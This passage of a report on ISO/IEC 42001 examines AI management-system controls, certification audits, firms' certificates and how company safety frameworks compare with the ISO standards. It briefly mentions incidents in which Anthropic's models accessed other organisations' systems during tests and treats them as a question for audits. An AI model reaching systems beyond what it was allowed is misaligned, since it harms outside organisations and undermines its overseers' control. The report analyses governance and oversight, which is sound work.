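| A.7 Data | 5 | Define requirements for data quality |
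| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report adverse impacts |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep to the system's intended use |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Check that suppliers fit the organisation's approach |

The 38 controls are grouped into nine areas, which have ten stated objectives because A.6 has one for managing development and another for the stages of the life cycle. People usually describe them as 38 controls under nine objectives.

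Most of the controls require an organisation to define, document or assess something. For instance, control A.6.2.4 requires it to define measures for testing a system and criteria for using them, but sets no pass mark.

### The statement of applicability

The organisation records its choices in a statement of applicability, which ISO/IEC 27001 also uses. The statement lists the necessary controls, including any the organisation designed itself, and gives the reasons for including or excluding controls. An organisation may leave out an Annex A control if, for example, its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or other external rule requires it.

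Part of the engineering firm's statement looks like this:

| Control | Included? | The firm's justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Impact on individuals | Yes | The tool affects people's chances of a job |
| A.6.2.3 Documentation of design | No | The supplier designs the tool |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Yes | The bias could get worse over time |
| A.7.6 Data preparation | No | The firm does not train the model or prepare its data |
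| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Yes | Fair treatment depends on the recruiters' review |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Yes | The firm depends on a tool it cannot inspect fully |

The statement is probably the most informative document in the system for an outsider, because it shows what the firm decided not to do. A customer who noticed that a developer had excluded the control on testing could ask why. But the firm need only make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so the customer may never see the statement.

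### Support and operation (clauses 7 and 8)

Clause 7 covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and records. The organisation must ensure that people whose work affects its AI performance are competent, and must keep evidence of this. The engineering firm gives its six recruiters half a day of training on the tool and on career gaps, and records who attended.

Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plan by running the controls, monitoring whether they work and keeping control of outside products that matter to the system. It must repeat the risk and impact assessments "at planned intervals" and when significant changes arise. The standard doesn't specify the interval, so the engineering firm picks one year, though it could have picked three.

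### Audit and correction (clauses 9 and 10)

Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by top management. The internal auditor may be an employee or an outsider, but the organisation must ensure that the audit is objective and impartial. At the engineering firm, the finance manager carries out the audit because she has no part in hiring. Certification audits are separate and are done by outside auditors, for whom ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements.

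After six months, the finance manager samples 40 rejected applications with career gaps and finds that ten have no record of a recruiter's review. This is a nonconformity, the standard's term for failing to fulfil a requirement. Breaking the firm's own rule counts because clause 9 requires the audit to cover the organisation's own requirements as well as those of the standard. The monitoring data also show that only 15 percent of applicants with gaps reached the shortlist, which is 75 percent of the rate for other applicants and below the firm's target.

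Clause 10 requires the firm to deal with the failure and its consequences, and to consider how to stop it from happening again. The firm does the following:

1. **Correction.** It searches all rejections since the system began and finds 50 that nobody reviewed. Recruiters read them and find three people they would have shortlisted. Two of those jobs are still open, so the firm contacts those applicants.
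2. **Cause.** All 50 cases came after the supplier updated the tool in May. The update changed how the tool records dates, so it stopped flagging some gaps. The firm had a process for suppliers, but it covered only the original purchase.
3. **Corrective action.** The firm now runs a set of old applications through each update before recruiters use it, and the supplier agrees to give two weeks' notice.
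4. **Check on the correction.** Three months later, every sampled rejection has a review. The shortlisting rate for applicants with gaps is 17 percent, or 85 percent of the rate for others.

The managing director goes through the finding at the next management review and asks whether the firm's other suppliers could cause the same problem. The firm then starts the cycle again with a new risk assessment based on what it has learned.

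The management system worked here. Without the audit, nobody would have noticed that the control had failed, and the applicants could not have known. But it worked partly because the firm had set itself a clear rule. If the control had been "recruiters review rejections where appropriate", the finance manager would have had trouble finding a breach.

### Which parts are mandatory?

| Part | Status | What an organisation must do |
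|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4–10 | Requirements | Meet all of them |
| Annex A | "Normative" | Compare its controls with the list, and justify what it leaves out |
| Annex B | "Normative", but worded as guidance | Consider the advice on carrying out the controls |
| Annex C | "Informative" | Nothing |
| Annex D | "Informative" | Nothing |

Annexes A and B are labelled "normative", which is misleading because the word usually means that a text forms part of the requirements. Annex A words each control as a duty, with "shall", but organisations need not use them all, according to its introduction. Annex B repeats the controls with "should" and adds practical advice, which an organisation must consider but may depart from without justification.

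Some of the most useful material on hiring is in Annex B, which advises organisations to consider fairness and whether a system affects people's "life opportunities", and to adjust models and data where bias makes the results unacceptable for the intended use. A firm could skip most of this and still conform, provided it met the clauses in some other way.

Annex C lists 11 possible objectives, such as fairness, safety and privacy, and seven sources of risk, such as the level of automation and poor training data. Annex D names sectors where organisations might use the standard, including employment, health and defence, and explains how to combine it with other management systems.

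### The companion documents

Three other documents support ISO/IEC 42001, each with its own function:

- **Terms: ISO/IEC 22989.** This document defines AI concepts and the roles of those involved, such as provider, producer and customer. ISO/IEC 42001 adopts its definitions, so it is the only one of the three that an organisation has to use.
- **Risk: ISO/IEC 23894.** Besides assessing and treating risks, this guide covers establishing the context, monitoring and keeping records, according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026).
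- **Impact: ISO/IEC 42005.** This guide covers how to assess what one AI system may do to people and societies. It includes advice on timing and on who should do the work, a list of types of harm and benefit, and a template.

ISO (2025), in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42005, adds a fourth document, ISO/IEC 38507, which is for boards and other governing bodies.

The engineering firm could have taken its scoring method from ISO/IEC 23894 and filled in the template from ISO/IEC 42005. That would have saved some work, but the firm would still have had to make the central decision itself. For example, ISO/IEC 42005 has a section on setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, but it is guidance, so an organisation does not have to adopt any.

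The terms may also change. Work on a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 began in October 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 22989 AMD 2*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC 42001 refers specifically to the 2022 edition, so new definitions would not automatically apply to it, and the two documents could use the same word differently for a while.

### How much risk is acceptable?

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the organisation to decide which systems to include, which tests to run, how well a system must perform and how often to audit it. The standard also does not assign security levels to a system's components, as *CEDAR-42001* (2026) notes in a discussion of AI that controls physical machines. The organisation's most important decision is how much risk to accept, because everything after it depends on that limit.

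Suppose a rival buys the same screening tool and gets the same test results, but sets its limit at 16 instead of 12. It records the risk, a manager accepts it, and the rival uses the tool with no extra review. Both firms could meet the standard. An auditor could object if the rival had rated the likelihood at 1 despite its own test, because the assessment would not be valid, but would have no similar basis for objecting to the limit. Discrimination law might still forbid the rival from using the tool this way, and its policy must include a commitment to obey the law, but applicants' protection would then come from the law rather than the standard.

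#### The case for leaving it open

No single limit could work for every use of AI. A 5 percent error rate might be fine in a film recommendation system but disastrous in one that calculates doses of medicine. A committee could hardly set a sensible limit for each use, and the ISO/IEC Directives' ban on performance levels for products would have ruled out many such limits anyway.

Standards committees also have little legitimacy to decide how much unfairness or danger a society should accept, because that is a political question and company employees do much of the drafting. Dhiman notes that context, contracts or the law must supply the definition of unacceptable risk, and describes the standard as neutral between jurisdictions. A company can therefore use one management system in countries whose laws set different limits.

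The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its voluntary framework for AI risk, under which an organisation's risk tolerance determines how much risk management it needs. NIST maps that provision to clause 6 of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) think that frameworks of this kind deliberately leave out strict scoring so that organisations can adapt them to their business. They also cite studies in logistics and clinical settings that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001. These gains mostly benefit the organisations and don't show that fewer people came to harm.

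#### The case against

The organisation sets the limit, but other people often suffer if it is wrong. The engineering firm uses the tool to save recruiters' time, while applicants bear most of the risk. The standard requires the firm to consider the applicants, but not to consult them or get their agreement. Annex B suggests consulting experts and users where necessary, but this is only guidance.

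Muhammad and colleagues also criticise the standard for having no classification of AI failures and no method for scoring the risk of a particular system. Two firms' scores therefore cannot be compared. A risk scored 8 at the engineering firm might be scored 15 at another. Much of the fall from 16 to 8 came from one manager's judgement that human review would halve the likelihood.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examined more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005, and found that risk-assessment frameworks were detailed about structure but gave organisations too little help in putting them into practice. A small firm with no specialist could therefore complete a template and still misunderstand the tool it was assessing.

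The objection about who bears the risk is more serious, but its seriousness depends on whether anything besides the standard limits that risk. In hiring, discrimination law usually does, so a standard that makes firms look for unfairness and keep records is a useful addition. Where the law sets no limit and the possible harm is very large, as with some frontier models, the standard adds little protection against a developer with a high tolerance for risk. Any limit then has to come from another source, such as the developer's own capability thresholds.

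ISO and IEC could reduce the problem without setting any limits themselves. An organisation currently has to justify leaving out a control on data preparation, but it does not have to justify how much risk it imposes on other people. When the committee reviews the standard, due by the end of 2028, it could require organisations to explain their risk criteria in writing and show them to the people affected. This would not breach the ban on performance levels for products. The rival firm would then have to explain to its applicants why it considered a score of 16 acceptable.

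## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is good evidence that a named part of a firm runs a management system that meets the standard, and that this part mostly followed its own rules in the cases the auditors checked. It is weak evidence that the firm's AI is safe, because an auditor can confirm that the firm applied its own risk criteria but not that those criteria were strict enough.

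EY CertifyPoint (2026) states on Google's certificate for ISO 9001, the quality standard, that the document "is not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, because the assessment relies on samples. Audits against ISO/IEC 42001 also rely on samples.

### How does a firm get certified?

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, sets out the rules that certification bodies must follow. Some come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of every kind of management system, and the rest from ISO/IEC 42006, which covers AI. The process goes like this:

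1. **Scope.** The firm proposes which products, sites and activities the certificate will cover. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.
2. **Stage 1 audit.** Auditors read the firm's documents, such as its AI policy and risk assessment, and judge whether it is ready. They point out anything that could count as a failure in stage 2, so the firm has a chance to fix it.
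3. **Stage 2 audit.** Auditors interview staff, watch people work and read a sample of records. They check that the system works and that the firm keeps to its own policies and procedures.
4. **Findings.** Auditors record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with evidence, but may not suggest a solution. The certification body must verify that the firm has fixed any major nonconformity before it issues a certificate. For a minor one, it only has to accept the firm's plan.
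5. **Decision.** Somebody who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.
6. **Surveillance audits.** Auditors return at least once a calendar year, the first time within 12 months. They need not cover the whole system on each visit.
7. **Recertification.** Auditors reassess the whole system in the third year, before the certificate expires.

A certification body must suspend a certificate if the firm persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses regular audits. If the firm doesn't fix the problem in time, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

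Sampling catches common failures much better than rare ones. Suppose the engineering firm with the screening tool has rejected 200 applicants with career gaps, and an outside auditor picks 20 of their files at random. If recruiters failed to review 50 of the 200, the auditor is almost certain to find at least one of them. If they missed only two, the auditor has about an 81 percent chance of seeing neither. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing files where a failure seems likely, and under ISO/IEC 42006 they are expected to select evidence by risk. But a frontier developer may do serious damage by making one exception to its rules in a thousand decisions, and an auditor could easily miss it.

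The audit also doesn't establish that the firm obeys the law. Auditors must know the laws that apply to AI and judge whether the management system can help the firm comply, but NABCB's checklist notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

### Who checks the auditors?

Accreditation bodies assess certification bodies, which assess firms. Anthropic (2025) reports that its certificate came from Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB).

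ANAB assesses whether Schellman is competent and impartial, and Schellman assesses whether Anthropic's management system meets the standard. Neither has to test Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so anyone who treats the certificate as evidence about the model is relying mostly on Anthropic's own tests.

The accreditation chain makes a fake certificate harder to pass off. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* points to a public directory where anyone can check whether a client's certificate is valid. Unaccredited companies can also sell certificates, so it helps to find out who, if anyone, accredited the certifier.

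#### What does ISO/IEC 42006 add?

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body, describes AI certification as a new market whose auditors need specific competence criteria. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to supply them. It adds rules on:

- **Experience.** An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI, plus 24 hours of training and some earlier audit experience.
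- **Independence.** A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name.
- **Secrets.** A firm must disclose in advance if it will withhold information, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body can't do an adequate audit without it, the audit can't go ahead.
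- **Incidents.** The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.
- **Audit time.** Certification bodies must calculate how long an audit needs. In the final draft, ISO (2025) tied this to the number of people involved in the AI life cycle.

The rules require only one year of AI-related work, so somebody who had spent it on a bank's fraud-detection system could meet that requirement and then audit a frontier developer. The team as a whole must be competent in the technical areas within the scope, and it can bring in experts to advise. But the developer's own staff will often know far more about the models than the team does. During a transition period, which appears to run to the end of 2027, a team leader can count information-security audits in place of AI audits.

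ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum standards for AI auditors. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Anthropic and Microsoft all announced their first certificates before it was published, though their first auditors may well have been good.

### Which AI firms hold certificates?

AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, in November 2024, according to *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (Patil). Google announced its certificate a month later (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Microsoft has at least two, one for its office assistant (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*) and one for its Azure cloud business (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI describes its certificate in *Security & privacy* but gives no date. Oracle has also announced a certificate,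 for Oracle America.

| Firm | Announced | Scope, as the firm describes it | Certifier (accreditor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman (ANAB) |
| Google | December 2024, for Google Cloud | Now Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | "Our AI management system" | Schellman (ANAB) |
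| Microsoft | March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; Copilot Studio added in 2026 | Mastermind (IAS) |
| Microsoft | July 2025 | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models, and Security Copilot | Mastermind (IAS) |
| OpenAI | Not dated | Consumer and business AI products and models, as "AI producer and AI provider" | Not named |

IAS is the International Accreditation Service. Google Cloud's ISO/IEC 42001 page gives Google's current scope, and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* name the AWS certifier.

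A reliable worldwide count of certificates is hard to find. It would also be hard to interpret, because a certificate covering one chatbot would count the same as one covering an entire cloud business.

#### Reading a scope statement

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful example because Microsoft is fairly clear about what its certificate covers. Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel and runs on language models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude.

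| Activity | Inside the certificate's scope? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft assesses the risks of Copilot | Yes |
| Microsoft reviews the companies that supply the models | Yes, as part of supplier management |
| OpenAI and Anthropic train those models | No, these are other companies' activities |
| A bank sets up Copilot for its staff | No, the bank is responsible for its own assessment |

Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says that a customer can use Microsoft's certificate in its own assessment, but must hire an assessor to examine its own controls and how it has set up Copilot.

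The certificate also doesn't depend on a particular model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft passed its 2026 audit with no nonconformities, although it had made GPT-5 the default and added Claude as an option since the first certificate. A management system's review process is meant to handle each new model. But a customer who chose Copilot in March 2025 partly because of its certificate may now be using a model released after the first audit. Microsoft called the 2026 result a "recertification", but in the usual three-year cycle, an audit after one year is a surveillance audit, which can be narrower.

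OpenAI's scope appears to be the widest, since it includes models as well as products and covers OpenAI's role as an AI producer. OpenAI writes that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system and displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified". The table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which enterprise products fall under three other audit programmes but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

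The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to determine. Anthropic's announcement names no products, and its help pages list the certificate in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has no scope statement. Customers can look for the scope in the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center. Anyone worried about dangerous capabilities would need to know whether the scope includes training and pre-release testing, or only the service that customers buy.

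### Does certification change what firms do?

There is little direct evidence about the effects of ISO/IEC 42001 certification. AWS, one of the earliest large firms to be certified, will not finish its first three-year cycle until late 2027. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects. The best evidence comes from older management-system standards, which use the same kind of audit.

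#### ISO 14001 and pollution

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied over 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their emissions more than the others did. A factory that already plans to clean up has more reason to get certified, so Potoski and Prakash took account of each facility's record of emissions and compliance, and tried to model the decision to join. These adjustments make the result more credible, but they can't fully replace an experiment. Philippe Barla's 2007 study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec found more mixed results, which differed between pollutants.

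This evidence applies only partly to AI. The American facilities had to comply with the Clean Air Act, and regulators could measure their emissions. The management system may have produced some of its benefit by helping managers meet existing legal limits. AI in hiring and medicine is similar, because the law sets limits and someone can count the errors. The most serious risks from frontier models are different, because there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to helping someone make a weapon.

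#### ISO 9001 and business results

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with matched companies that didn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000 in California. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. The adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

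Matching controls for differences that researchers can observe, such as size and industry, but not for the ambition of a firm's managers. A firm may also seek a certificate because it expects to win a large customer, and then grow because of that customer. The commercial benefits probably carry over to AI, since cloud providers already advertise their certificates to business customers. The study gives much less reason to expect that people outside the firm will be safer.

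#### Certificates without changes in practice

Some firms get certified and carry on much as before. Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001: A Rational Myth?* (2007) examined certified organisations in Canada and described much of the adoption as ceremonial, with documents that did not reflect everyday work. The study was small and qualitative, so it can't establish how common this is. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly, although both held the same certificate.

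This finding probably applies to AI more than the others do, because it concerns how people respond to audits rather than a particular technology. The problem may be even worse in AI, because people turned down for a job have no way of knowing that a recruiter skipped a review, whereas a factory's neighbours can sometimes smell that its environmental policy isn't working.

#### Who pays the auditor?

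Firms choose and pay their own certification bodies, which gives a certifier a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment on a similar arrangement at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the plants often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

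The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence than the studies of certification because random assignment largely removes the selection problem. But its auditors measured pollution rather than assessing management systems, and accreditation bodies can act against ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, so we can't assume that AI certifiers are as unreliable. Still, the experiment suggests that who pays the auditor matters and that random repeat checks would help. The companies that signed the White House accord will also choose the outside auditors they promised to hire.

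### Does certification reward paperwork?

Critics can reasonably say that certification rewards good documentation over strong safeguards, since most of what an auditor examines is documents. A firm can also reduce its risk of failing an audit by promising less in its policies, because auditors hold it to those policies. When AWS and Microsoft report audits with no findings, outsiders can't tell whether the systems were excellent, the rules were easy to follow or the auditors were lenient.

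Annual visits are also too infrequent for products that change every few weeks. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that developers alter models, safety layers and instructions after release, so the system an inspector sees may not be the one running a week later. A certified firm must promptly tell its certifier about major changes to its management system, but replacing a model may not count as a major change if the process stays the same.

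Even so, records make it possible to find out what went wrong. The engineering firm could trace its missing reviews to the supplier's update only because it kept records. Records also make lying riskier, because a manager who signs a false one leaves evidence. Certification bodies must keep records on a client for the current cycle and one full cycle after it, so an investigator could look back several years. Anyone can also complain to a certification body about a firm it has certified. The body must then consider whether the firm's management system is working, and it can make an unannounced visit.

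Both arguments are partly right, because paperwork doesn't prevent a failure unless somebody acts on it, but preventing the next failure is much harder without it. The records help the public less than the firm, since most of them are confidential. Certifiers generally can't share what they learn about a client without its consent or a legal requirement. When someone complains about a firm, both the firm and the complainant have a say in whether the outcome becomes public.

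The incidents in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems during tests are a good example. If the test environments were within the scope of Anthropic's certificate, auditors should be able to establish at the next surveillance audit which control failed and whether Anthropic has fixed it. If they weren't, the certificate is no evidence either way about how well Anthropic contains its models during tests. Anthropic could show whether the test environments were in scope by publishing its scope and statement of applicability with the certificate, along with any findings about the incidents. Other certified developers could do the same, and customers are well placed to ask them to.

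## How closely do company safety frameworks match the ISO standards?

Company safety frameworks and the ISO standards follow much the same steps but have different strengths. The frameworks specify particular dangers and the firm's planned response, while the standards describe a more careful process and leave the firm to identify the dangers and set the limits. The overlap is small enough that a developer could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still break its own framework, or follow its framework and fail a certification audit.

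### The Oxford comparison

A group led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has compared the two step by step. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, took the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta and set them mainly against four documents:

- **ISO 31000**, general guidelines on managing risk in any organisation
- **ISO/IEC 23894**, which applies ISO 31000 to AI
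- **ISO/IEC Guide 51**, for committees that write standards dealing with safety
- **ISO 14971**, on risk management for medical devices

The paper describes differences without scoring them, so the verdicts below on which side is stronger are an interpretation of its findings. It covers five frameworks chosen because they are among the most established, and a comparison with weaker ones would probably favour the standards more. It also covers only what the firms published, and a firm may do more in private. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 are guides, so a firm that ignores their advice breaks no requirement.

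Companies have also revised their frameworks. The comparison appeared on 9 October 2025 and cites version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a version 3.0 dated 22 September. Anthropic has since dropped its unconditional promise to halt training. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, whose staff also scored the frameworks of twelve companies, so the comparison and those scores are not fully independent.

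#### Responsibilities

The ISO standards are stronger than the company frameworks on accountability. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and give oversight bodies the separate job of checking that it does. The companies also name responsible people or committees, but the arrangements vary. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide whether certain safeguards are sufficient, while OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee with an oversight role. The firms promised "sufficient resources" in Seoul, but most of the frameworks are vague about whether the people responsible will get enough staff and money.

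The company frameworks cover reporting problems and outside scrutiny better than the standards they were compared with. Several have channels for reporting breaches, some cover serious incidents, and OpenAI's mentions third-party testing. Ziosi and colleagues found little of this in the general risk standards. Part of that gap comes from which standards they chose, since ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on reporting concerns and communicating incidents.

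#### Risk criteria

Only the company frameworks contain actual limits, but the ISO standards are much better on how to justify one. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to decide how they will define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep their measurements consistent, and account for several risks that occur together. The companies rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic is one of the more open, since it says that its safety levels loosely follow the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories.

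The frameworks also don't establish that a firm's levels are comparable across risks. Level 4 for weapons may not be as dangerous as level 4 for automated AI research, so a reader can't tell whether the firm is equally cautious about both.

#### Risk identification

The standards are stronger than the company frameworks on identifying risks. An organisation following them considers sources of risk, possible events, the people affected and the limits of its own knowledge. The companies mostly start from a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI adds a danger to its list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's test is similar.

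Such filters keep a framework focused, but they can exclude serious risks. The UN's scientific panel documented links between flattering chatbots and severe harm to mental health. That harm builds up gradually and people can recover from it, so it might well fail the last part of OpenAI's test. However, a fixed list prevents a firm from overlooking biological weapons because of a poorly run workshop, which could happen in an open-ended process.

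#### Risk analysis

The frameworks are more advanced on testing, with procedures that general risk standards mostly lack. Anthropic and Microsoft begin with a quick check for warning signs and run a fuller evaluation if the result is worrying. Google DeepMind tries to give its models extra software during tests, because customers will do the same.

The standards call for an organisation to estimate from its test results how likely and how severe a harm is, but the frameworks seldom explain how a test score becomes such an estimate. Stelling and colleagues found one framework that named the biology tests the firm would run but not the score that would cause concern. ISO 14971 is also much stricter about relying on earlier analysis. A manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically working out how the differences between the two could create hazards. Meta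 and Anthropic also compare new models with earlier ones, but it is unclear whether they examine the differences as carefully.

#### Risk evaluation

Company safety frameworks and the ISO standards use a central term, "evaluation", for different steps. In the ISO vocabulary, "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of an analysis with the risk criteria. AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which ISO would count as part of the analysis. An engineer and an auditor could therefore both confirm that "evaluation is complete" and mean different things.

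The frameworks are better than the standards at specifying in advance what a company will do at each risk threshold. Meta ties its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. ISO 31000 allows many more outcomes, including doing nothing further. The standards are stronger on procedure, since they say an organisation should record the decision and have the right level of management confirm it. Guide 51 also calls for an evaluation both before and after safeguards are in place. Microsoft compares risk before and after safeguards, but this is less common in the other frameworks.

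#### Risk treatment

The frameworks again offer measures that are more useful for frontier AI, such as filters against misuse, additional training to change a model's behaviour, and release in stages. The standards have the better method because they require reasons for choosing a measure, a plan for carrying it out and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI is unusual in setting out how it will choose safeguards and judge whether they are sufficient.

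Guide 51 also ranks safety measures. The designer should first make the product inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. For a language model, this order would put removing dangerous material from the training data first, filtering the model's answers second, and a warning in the terms of use last.

### Where does ISO/IEC 42001 fit in?

Ziosi and colleagues largely leave out ISO/IEC 42001 because it governs an organisation's processes as a whole, and risk management is only one part of that. This sensibly limits the comparison, but it omits the standard that AI developers advertise to their customers.

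The table below fills the gap by matching the eight Seoul commitments with the nearest parts of ISO/IEC 42001. It is an original reading of the two texts, with no official status, and other readers could reasonably move some of the ratings. Dhiman warns that tables of this kind make instruments look interchangeable when they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk. The ratings therefore compare actions and ignore headings:

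- **Full:** a firm that meets ISO/IEC 42001 has also done what the pledge asks.
- **Partial:** the firm has done some of it, but may have avoided the hardest part.
- **None:** the firm need not have done what the pledge asks.

| Seoul item | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Clauses 6.1, 8.2 and 8.4 | Partial | The firm must assess risks and impacts repeatedly, but need not test for dangerous capabilities |
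| II. Thresholds | Clause 6.1, on risk criteria | Partial | The firm must separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but need not set a threshold for severe ones or explain its choice to anyone outside |
| III. Mitigations | Clauses 6.1 and 8.3 | Partial | The firm must plan and justify its controls, but none of the listed controls is specifically about theft of model weights |
| IV. Stopping | Clause 6.1; control A.6.2.5, on deployment | None | Item IV adds a promise to stop, whereas the standard lets management accept the remaining risk |
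| V. Improvement | Clauses 8.3 and 10.1 | Partial | The firm must improve its system and revisit safeguards that fail, but need not contribute to safety science |
| VI. Governance | Clauses 5.1, 5.3 and 7.1; control A.3.2 | Full | Both texts require assigned roles and sufficient resources (the rows above rate whether the firm keeps items I–V) |
| VII. Publication | Clauses 5.2 and 7.4; control A.8.5 | Partial | The firm must decide what to tell outsiders, which could be very little |
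| VIII. Outside involvement | Clause 9.2, on internal audit | None | An employee may do the audit, and the firm need not explain publicly whether outsiders take part |

Only one of the eight items has a full match, and it concerns governance, where the Oxford comparison also found the standards strong. The missing match on item IV matters most, because the promise to stop is the firms' strongest. Item VIII matters less, because a firm can close that gap with a paragraph on its website. A certified firm could also name its certification body there, provided it made clear what the audit covered.

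Nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 conflicts with the Seoul commitments, so a firm that wants to meet them can use the standard to organise the work. Several of the partial matches would become full if the firm chose strict settings, but outsiders can't tell from a certificate whether it did.

#### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 fits the standard better than the Seoul commitments do, because it is mostly about controls and audits. The ratings have the same meaning and the same unofficial status:

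| Layer of the accord | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls on models | Clauses 8.1 and 9.1; controls A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.6 | Partial | The firm must test and monitor its systems, but not for cyber, biological or chemical dangers in particular |
| 2. Internal team that checks the controls | Clauses 9.2 and 10.2 | Full | Internal audit and corrective action do the same job |
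| 3. Independent external auditor | No clause, but certification involves one | Partial | A certified firm has an outside auditor, whose scope may leave out the controls in layer 1 |
| 4. Independent board committee | Clause 9.3, on management review | Partial | Top management must review audit results, but an independent committee exists partly to oversee top management |

A certification audit is quite similar to the outside assessment that the accord calls for. At least three of the six signatories (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) already have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and they may be tempted to offer that audit as proof that they kept the accord. That would be fair only if the audit covered their controls on dangerous capabilities.

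### A model near the biological-weapons threshold

The two kinds of rule can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a developer has promised to act if a model would at least double the share of novices who can correctly plan a set of laboratory tasks relevant to making a known pathogen. With only the internet, 20 percent of novices succeed, so the threshold is 40 percent. In an early test of a new model, 35 percent succeed.

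A typical company framework would require roughly this:

1. **Look harder.** The result is close to the threshold, so the firm runs a fuller evaluation. The testers switch off the model's refusals and give it better tools, and 45 percent of novices now succeed. The model has crossed the threshold.
2. **Add safeguards.** The firm applies the measures it promised for this level, such as a filter on dangerous biology questions and better protection of the model's weights.
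3. **Test again.** With the safeguards on, 22 percent succeed, which is close to the figure without AI.
4. **Decide.** Named executives approve the release and inform the board. If the figure had stayed above 40 percent, the firm would have had to withhold the model.

ISO/IEC 42001 would require the firm to assess the harm that misuse could do and compare the risk with the firm's own criteria. If the risk was too high, the firm would choose controls and have managers accept the remaining risk. It could easily end up with the same filter and the same protection for the model weights.

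But it might not. Suppose the developer uses the same scale as the engineering firm with the screening tool, which multiplies likelihood by impact and accepts any score up to 6. It gives a biological attack the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, because nobody is known to have carried one out with a model's help. The score is 5, so the developer can follow its risk procedure, record the risk as acceptable and release the model with no extra safeguards, even though this breaks its framework.

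A good auditor could object that a scale does not give valid results if it rates a pandemic as only five times as bad as the mildest harm. The firm could then adopt a better scale and set a higher limit, which the auditor could hardly challenge.

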